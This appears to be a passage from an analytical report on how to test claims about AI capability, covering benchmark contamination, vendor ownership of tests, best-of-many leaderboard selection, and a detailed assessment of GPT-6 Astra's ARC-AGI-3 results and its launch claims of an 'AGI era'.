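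Kshetrimayum and colleagues write that claims of quantum advantage depend on the state of classical algorithms, and they want the classical comparisons continually updated. Several of them work for Multiverse Computing, which sells software based on tensor networks, the family of methods that includes matrix product states and the Flatiron approach, but the history supports them. In 2019 Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for a calculation its quantum chip had done in 200 seconds. IBM soon argued that a few days would be enough. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) then reported doing it in 304 seconds on a Chinese supercomputer, about a billion times faster than Google's estimate. IBM made its own claim in 2023, and by that September a laptop could simulate the experiment in two seconds, according to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational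 advantage* (2024).

Anyone who repeated the 10,000-year figure in 2022 was wrong, although it was a serious estimate in 2019. A dated verdict prevents this kind of mistake. It should include the date, the version tested, the methods tried and what new result would reopen the question. Hernández did part of this when she wrote that there was no quantum advantage "(yet)". In AI, a verdict of failure needs a date even more than a verdict of success, because the next model may pass.

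The three rules here, on scope, named methods and dates, are adapted from the annealer dispute, and AI evaluators have not adopted them as a standard.

### Why outsiders find AI claims harder to test

D-Wave's claim was about what classical computers could not do, so critics could test it without an annealer, using only classical computers and the problems. King had put the data online, which does not make a spin glass any easier to simulate. Tindall and colleagues and Krinitsin and colleagues both ran their programs on the same instances that the annealer had solved.

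Publishing a set of AI test questions can spoil it through contamination. A tester also needs the AI system itself, which is usually on the vendor's computers. The vendor decides who can use it, at what price and for how long, and can change it without notice. This leaves several kinds of score, and they deserve different amounts of trust:

| Who runs the test | What outsiders can check | What can still go wrong |
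|---|---|---|
| The vendor, on its own tasks | Almost nothing | It can choose easy tasks or the best of many runs |
| The vendor, on public tasks | Whether they get the same score | The system may have seen the answers |
| An outside tester, on public tasks | The score and the settings | The system may have seen the answers |
| An outside tester, on private tasks | The tester's methods and reputation | The vendor may own or see the tasks, or supply a special version |

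An outsider has to take more on trust in the first row than in the others. A vendor's own score can still be accurate, since vendors often know best how to run their systems, and a false score that customers can easily check would damage them.

### Who owns the test

The last row is about FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only after that report that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025 it explained that OpenAI owned 300 of the problems and had access to nearly all the questions and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about this. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

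When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. As with the ARC puzzles, the public o3 was not the model that OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch AI had since changed the set of problems, so the score doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated. But the ownership made an innocent gap look suspicious, and outsiders had no quick way to find out why the scores differed.

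Epoch AI's remedy was to prepare about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. As with Clerion 3's used and fresh tasks, a much lower score on those problems would suggest that the vendor's access had helped. Paying for a good test is useful and necessary, but it becomes a problem when the payer also gets the answers or when readers learn about the payment only after the score.

To test a commercial model on private tasks, the tester sends them to the vendor's computers, where the vendor could in principle store them. ARC Prize therefore calls the puzzles it uses for commercial models "semi-private". It keeps a separate set for competition entries, which run without internet access on machines the vendor doesn't control. A tester who can't run a model that way can replace the tasks regularly and get the vendor's written promise not to keep them.

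### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, lets the public do the judging. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model rated d points above another should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests, so a lead of 20 points means winning about 53%.

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had a rating of 1,417, which put it second on LMArena. Meta said in small print that the rated version was "experimental" and tuned for conversation. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the first version was customised to please voters.

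Later that month, Singh and colleagues published a wider study of the site, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. They estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. LMArena disputed parts of the study and replied that a company that submits more models is not treating others unfairly.

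Choosing the highest of several scores tends to overstate how good the chosen version is. If 27 versions are equally good and each measured rating has a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. The site can remove this error by discarding the old votes and collecting new ones after the vendor has chosen a version. If the versions really differ, choosing the best is ordinary product development, and the vendor deserves the higher rating as long as it sells the version it tested.

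The ratings are still useful for measuring which answers people prefer at first sight, which is hard to measure any other way. But voters rarely check a long calculation or a legal citation, so a high rating is weak evidence of general capability, even if everyone follows the rules.

### What regulators can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a vendor, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its API or by other means, including the source code. If it finds a breach, it can order changes, restrict the model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

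No independent tester has powers like these, but the Commission can use them only to check whether a vendor complies with the Act or to investigate serious risks from the most capable models. It has no general duty to check whether advertisements are true. The Commission can fine a vendor for misleading it about a model's abilities in reply to a formal request, but national consumer authorities would normally handle the same exaggeration on the vendor's website.

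The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against exaggerated claims about AI. In April 2025 it announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing found the program 53% accurate on general text, about as good as tossing a coin, and that the model behind it had been trained or tuned only on academic writing. The final order, issued in August, bars Workado from claiming that such products are effective unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim.

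This was a small case about one product, but it involved the fault this report is about. Workado advertised a result for one kind of text as if it covered every kind. If the company had good evidence for academic writing, limiting its claim to academic writing might have kept it out of trouble. The order also rightly requires the company to have evidence before it makes a claim, rather than leaving customers to prove the claim false afterwards.

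Regulators are slow, however. Workado's case took about four months from announcement to final order, not counting the investigation, and by then a leading AI company may have replaced its model. Regulators are better at punishing false claims than at helping a customer decide which system to buy now.

### What outsiders need

Outsiders need some information and some access to test a claim. The following list is a proposed minimum, in addition to the earlier list on harness, attempts and cost. Its entries are for Clerion 3, the invented office product.

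| What outsiders need | Entry for Clerion 3 |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and its date | The template with its five blanks filled in, published on 1 June 2026 |
| Comparators beaten, lost to and not tried | Beat temporary staff at matching invoices, lost to a two-day script, not compared with specialist legal software |
| Ownership of the test | An outside tester drew the tasks and keeps them, and the vendor paid a fixed fee in advance |
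| Who saw the tasks or answers | Nobody at the vendor before the test |
| Versions tried | Six, with all their scores published |
| Version on sale | The same one that was tested, the release of 4 May |
| Access for other testers | The same release at the normal price until May 2027 |
| Right to publish | Anyone may publish results, good or bad, without the vendor's approval |
| Records | A second tester can inspect every answer and every reviewer's mark, in confidence |

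The right to publish matters because software companies have a history of denying it. Some database licences have long banned customers from publishing performance tests. People call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose measurements in the 1980s annoyed Oracle.

Testers also need to be able to afford the work. Repeating the test of Clerion 3 on 400 tasks, at $30 of computing per task, would cost $12,000, not including reviewers' pay. A university group might afford that once but not for every release. The vendor could offer free use, as long as it cannot withdraw the offer when it dislikes the results. A tester should then run some of the tasks from an ordinary customer's account to check that customers get the same system.

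A vendor may have good reasons to withhold some of this, such as security or its customers' privacy, but it can let a second tester see confidential material without publishing it. If the vendor refuses, its claim may still be true, but buyers should treat the claim as not independently verified.

The outside tester could report: "On 30 June 2026, reviewers accepted 71% of first drafts by Clerion 3, release of 4 May, on 400 purchasing tasks. We did not test other departments." If the vendor brings out a new release in September, this result still applies to the old one, but neither the vendor nor its critics can claim a score for the new one until someone tests it.

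## The whole procedure applied to GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might one day trace the creation of AGI to this model. According to Information Age, Jensen Huang of Nvidia then wrote that "AGI has arrived", though he had already said in March that we had achieved it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", while allowing that it was "close, at least".

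Much of the excitement was about GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of Chollet's puzzles. OpenAI published it next to the 7.8% scored by its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores are genuine, but the comparison is misleading, and neither score is nearly enough to establish an "AGI era".

### Three claims and no definition

Brockman's remark is hard to test because no result could show that a feeling was unreasonable. A tester can still split it into claims about mechanism, performance and usefulness.

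ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives better evidence about mechanism than most launches provide. Astra kept notes while it played, in a shorthand it made up. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing two mechanisms that it identified by the code numbers of their colours. Nobody had told it what the mechanisms did, so recall is a poor explanation. Gary Marcus, one of the critics who replied to the *Nature* essay, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that reports suggested "a genuine advance". He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, which nobody outside OpenAI knew.

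The performance claim needs a definition, and OpenAI did not choose one. Its charter refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark measures something close to that, using tasks from 44 occupations, but EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that the company had reported no result for Astra on it.

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that another OpenAI phrase, "generally smarter than humans", doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. These are nearly the same as the blanks in the template. She also said no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against. That goes too far, because a tester can name one definition and report whether Astra meets it. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old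 can do and Astra can't. He is probably right that people will find some, but a few such failures would not show that Astra is narrow.

ARC Prize does define AGI, based on how efficiently a system learns compared with people. ARC-AGI-3 measures that efficiency, but only for one kind of skill.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games. Each shows a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and should win. The model has to find out by experiment what the objects do and what counts as winning, and later levels require it to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

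The score depends on the number of actions a system takes, compared with people who were also new to the game. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the level score as

(h/a)²

with a maximum of 115%. If people need 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Reasoning between actions costs nothing. Later levels count for more and unfinished levels count as zero, so a system that finishes only the first four of five levels can score at most 67% for that game. The final score is the average over all the games.

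A system could therefore score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people need, or by playing 63% of the games perfectly and getting nowhere in the rest, so the score isn't the share of games won. A system can also score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level. In a game with five levels, a system that earns 115% on the first four needs only 70% on the last, which it can earn with about 20% more actions than the baseline.

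When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model it tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### The human baseline and other comparators

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, with about ten people trying each game once. It paid them for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. In its best-known result against people, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average.

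The typical person is further behind Astra than this suggests, because the median excludes people who gave up. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). As with ARC-AGI-2, "100% solvable by humans" describes the panel rather than a typical person.

On the hardest levels, the human baseline comes from very few players. Only 2 of 12 players finished the public game sp80, so under ARC Prize's rule the slower player's result counts as the "median" for its last level. But a few weak baselines can't explain Astra's lead on 96% of levels. Nobody compared Astra with the best human players, so the result does not show that it beats them.

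Astra can also be compared with a specialist system. Tufa Labs, a research company, built an agent for these games that won an ARC Prize contest in June. ARC Prize reports that this version ran on Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and played by writing and running Python code. By December, Tufa Labs had won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The competition uses different private games and limits computing power, so its scores are only roughly comparable with Astra's. But Tufa Labs' result suggests that a system built for these games can score around 70%, and only Astra's higher result is clearly above that.

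The phrase "most intelligent" requires a comparison with rival models, and OpenAI's launch tables did not fully support the claim. In those tables, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam (65.0% to 57.2%) and on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (65.7 to 61.2).

### How ARC Prize chose the games

ARC Prize set up its own studio to make the games. The designers could use only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and things fall, and no letters, numbers or cultural symbols. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished it. It also tested the games with programs that pressed buttons at random, which could beat a level at most once in 10,000 tries. The easy opening levels were allowed a higher rate.

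Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and reserves another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practising on the public games should help less than it would on most benchmarks.

A developer could still generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours for ARC's number codes in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. OpenAI says that the two settings it changed for ARC-AGI-3 do not specifically target the benchmark, but that statement does not cover Astra's training.

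The games are a reasonable sample of short puzzles that people can solve without preparation, but not of work. ARC Prize itself says they have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Astra's score therefore shows that at least one AI system can work out unfamiliar rules very efficiently, which many people doubted in March.

### Two harnesses

A model makes each move in response to a separate request. ARC Prize's standard harness gives it back the notes it chose to write in its earlier replies, but not the hidden reasoning behind them. If it works out that a red block opens a door but writes only "move left", it may have to discover what the block does again on the next turn.

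The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses two features of OpenAI's API. One passes the hidden reasoning back to the model with the next request, in a form ARC Prize can't read. The other, compaction, condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue to use its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort:

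| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

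With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter. This answers the possible objection that Astra won only because the scoring allowed unlimited reasoning between moves. Retaining what it had learned mattered much more. The adapter also made the runs cheaper, because the model repeated less work.

The 99.9% score is the best of six results, which show little trend from low effort to maximum. Their average, 98.3%, is probably a better estimate of what another run would score. OpenAI says in its launch post that its scores are the maximum at any effort. But it also quotes the result about 96% of levels, which comes from the maximum-effort run that scored 98.6%, so the two most-quoted figures describe different runs.

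Astra cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus. If they finish 42% of games, as they did on the public set, that comes to about $35 for each finished game. ARC Prize also calculates that powering a person's brain with electricity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, but the person still has to be paid.

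### What the jump from 7.8% really was

Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, but Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an enormous gain for one generation of models, and it is enough by itself for the lowest grade, which requires a model to do better than its predecessor under equal conditions.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained the mix-up and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated it, but its headline overstates the harness's role. OpenAI had already tried the same two settings on Sol in July, and The Decoder reports that Sol reached 38.3%. Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness, and OpenAI's title described the new result as a tripling, so the 38.3% was apparently also on the public games (OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the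 ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)). If the harness alone explained Astra's score, Sol should have come much closer to it, especially on easier games.

A harness written for these games can raise scores far more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. Sol then scored 95% on the public games. Much of that improvement came from people who knew what kind of game to expect, so it is weak evidence about how general Sol is.

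ARC Prize had originally refused to use any harness on its official leaderboard because of results like these. In one of its early tests, a harness that researchers had built while looking at three of the games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on one other game but left it at 0% on a second.

OpenAI's adapter doesn't have this fault. Any developer can use its features for any task, and nobody designed it around the games. People remember their earlier reasoning as they play, so removing a model's reasoning after every move is a strange way to compare it with people. The adapter result therefore better measures what a customer can get from Astra. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize now reports both results.

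### How even Astra's results were

Astra's scores in OpenAI's launch tables vary widely. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It scored 50.0% on OpenAI's internal design tasks, 41.4% on a test of business workflows called AutomationBench, and 40.9% on internal data science tasks. The lower scores are on the tasks that look most like office work, though the gaps are only a rough measure of unevenness. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work showed the same pattern.

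Artificial Analysis (2026) filled part of the gap OpenAI had left. On its adapted version of GDPval, Astra's rating was about 45 points lower than Sol's. If these ratings follow the same formula as LMArena's, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol, the model it replaced. Artificial Analysis noted that Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1, so Astra may have been stopping too early. More persistence might make up the difference, but as tested, Astra did slightly worse than Sol on the benchmark closest to OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

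### Longer and messier tasks

The adapter scores can't show how Astra's performance falls as games get harder, because that performance had almost no room to fall. Most of the games also take a person only a few minutes.

Artificial Analysis has a more demanding test, AA-Briefcase, made up of multi-week projects with many linked tasks and thousands of files. Astra scored about 90 rating points higher than Sol, which means it would win about 63% of comparisons between the two. Its analysis improved, but its presentation got worse. This result, together with METR's finding of a time horizon of about a working week on software tasks, is good evidence that Astra handled long work better than earlier models. The AA-Briefcase ratings don't show how Astra compares with people on such projects, because they only compare models with each other.

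### Launch figures that changed

OpenAI published its launch post shortly after 2 p.m. New York time, withdrew it for reasons it said it could not disclose, and put it back later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that several results had changed. The last column below also includes OpenAI's later corrections:

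| Result | First version | That evening | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, recent ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

All five figures are now back to their original values, but many people read the post while they were different. The changes did not all favour Astra. Sol's cybersecurity score doubled for a while, and OpenAI raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health test. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates.

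Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that last-minute changes are normal because the model and its settings are often still changing. Forlini's evidence fits either explanation.

More documentation would help settle it. Reuel and Hardy noticed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many questions its hallucination test contains. A fall from 4% to 2% could easily be chance on a test of 200 questions, where it means four fewer errors, but almost certainly not on a test of 5,000, where it means 100 fewer.

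The draft that OpenAI sent to reporters before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. ARC Prize measured exactly that score with the adapter at maximum effort, so OpenAI probably replaced that run with the better one at high effort. The change added little more than a point, and the lower figure was more representative.

### What other testers found, and when

On launch day, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. Sceptics could reasonably cite this as evidence that Astra had hardly improved. Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private ones, and by 9 September the unchanged model scored 53 to Sol's 47. Astra was now level with Fable 5.1, at about 40% of Fable's cost per task. The launch-day tie is no longer the firm's verdict, because the firm has replaced the index that produced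 it.

ARC Prize refused to call Astra AGI. It described the result as a "step-function change", but said it had made clear when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its reasons were that the games are small and have fixed rules and goals. Those reasons would have been just as valid if Astra had scored 5%, so ARC Prize was not raising its standard because Astra did well.

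Some of ARC Prize's earlier statements were less careful. It once wrote that we could declare that AGI had arrived when a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". It also released its human results with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Astra has since closed the gap those results showed, so ARC Prize can no longer use it as evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, though closing the gap doesn't prove that it has.

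Other models soon caught up with Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, both from November. Faisal reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon's scores were further apart, at 97.5% and 49.8%. Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, so the best model again depends on the set-up.

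If scoring 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 had made Astra an AGI, several models from three companies would now have a similar claim. The test now barely distinguishes the leading models when they use adapters. ARC Prize plans to release a successor in early 2027 that tests whether AI can invent new ideas.

### The completed assessment

| Question | Evidence | Finding | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Brockman's "AGI era" remark | It names no tasks, level or budget | What result would make Brockman withdraw it |
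| Which definition could Astra fail? | OpenAI's charter, and no GDPval score | OpenAI left its own definition untested | Whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work |
| What is the comparator? | First-time players who completed each level | Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels | How it compares with the best players |
| How did the testers choose the tasks? | 55 semi-private games, unlike the public ones | A fair test of short puzzles, not of work | Whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games |
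| What did the score require? | Two harnesses at six effort levels | 62.7% or 98.6% at maximum effort | How Sol would do on the same games with the adapter |
| How even are the results? | OpenAI's launch tables and the adapted GDPval | Near-perfect on some tests, about 40% on others | How uneven people would be on the same tests |
| Do they hold on longer tasks? | AA-Briefcase and METR's time horizon | Better than earlier models | How it compares with people on long projects |
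| Who checked, and when? | ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis, September 2026 | Outsiders confirmed a large improvement | How OpenAI's internal tests work |

The strongest claim this evidence supports is: "In tests published on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% on 55 semi-private puzzle games without instructions, at about $315 a game. It ran at maximum effort, with its reasoning preserved between moves. In that set-up, it used fewer actions than the median successful first-time player on 96% of levels."

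That sentence supports the third of the four grades, good performance on fresh tasks from a declared population, for short, self-contained puzzle games. The launch evidence supports only the second grade, good performance on chosen benchmarks, for the much broader capability that "AGI era" implies.
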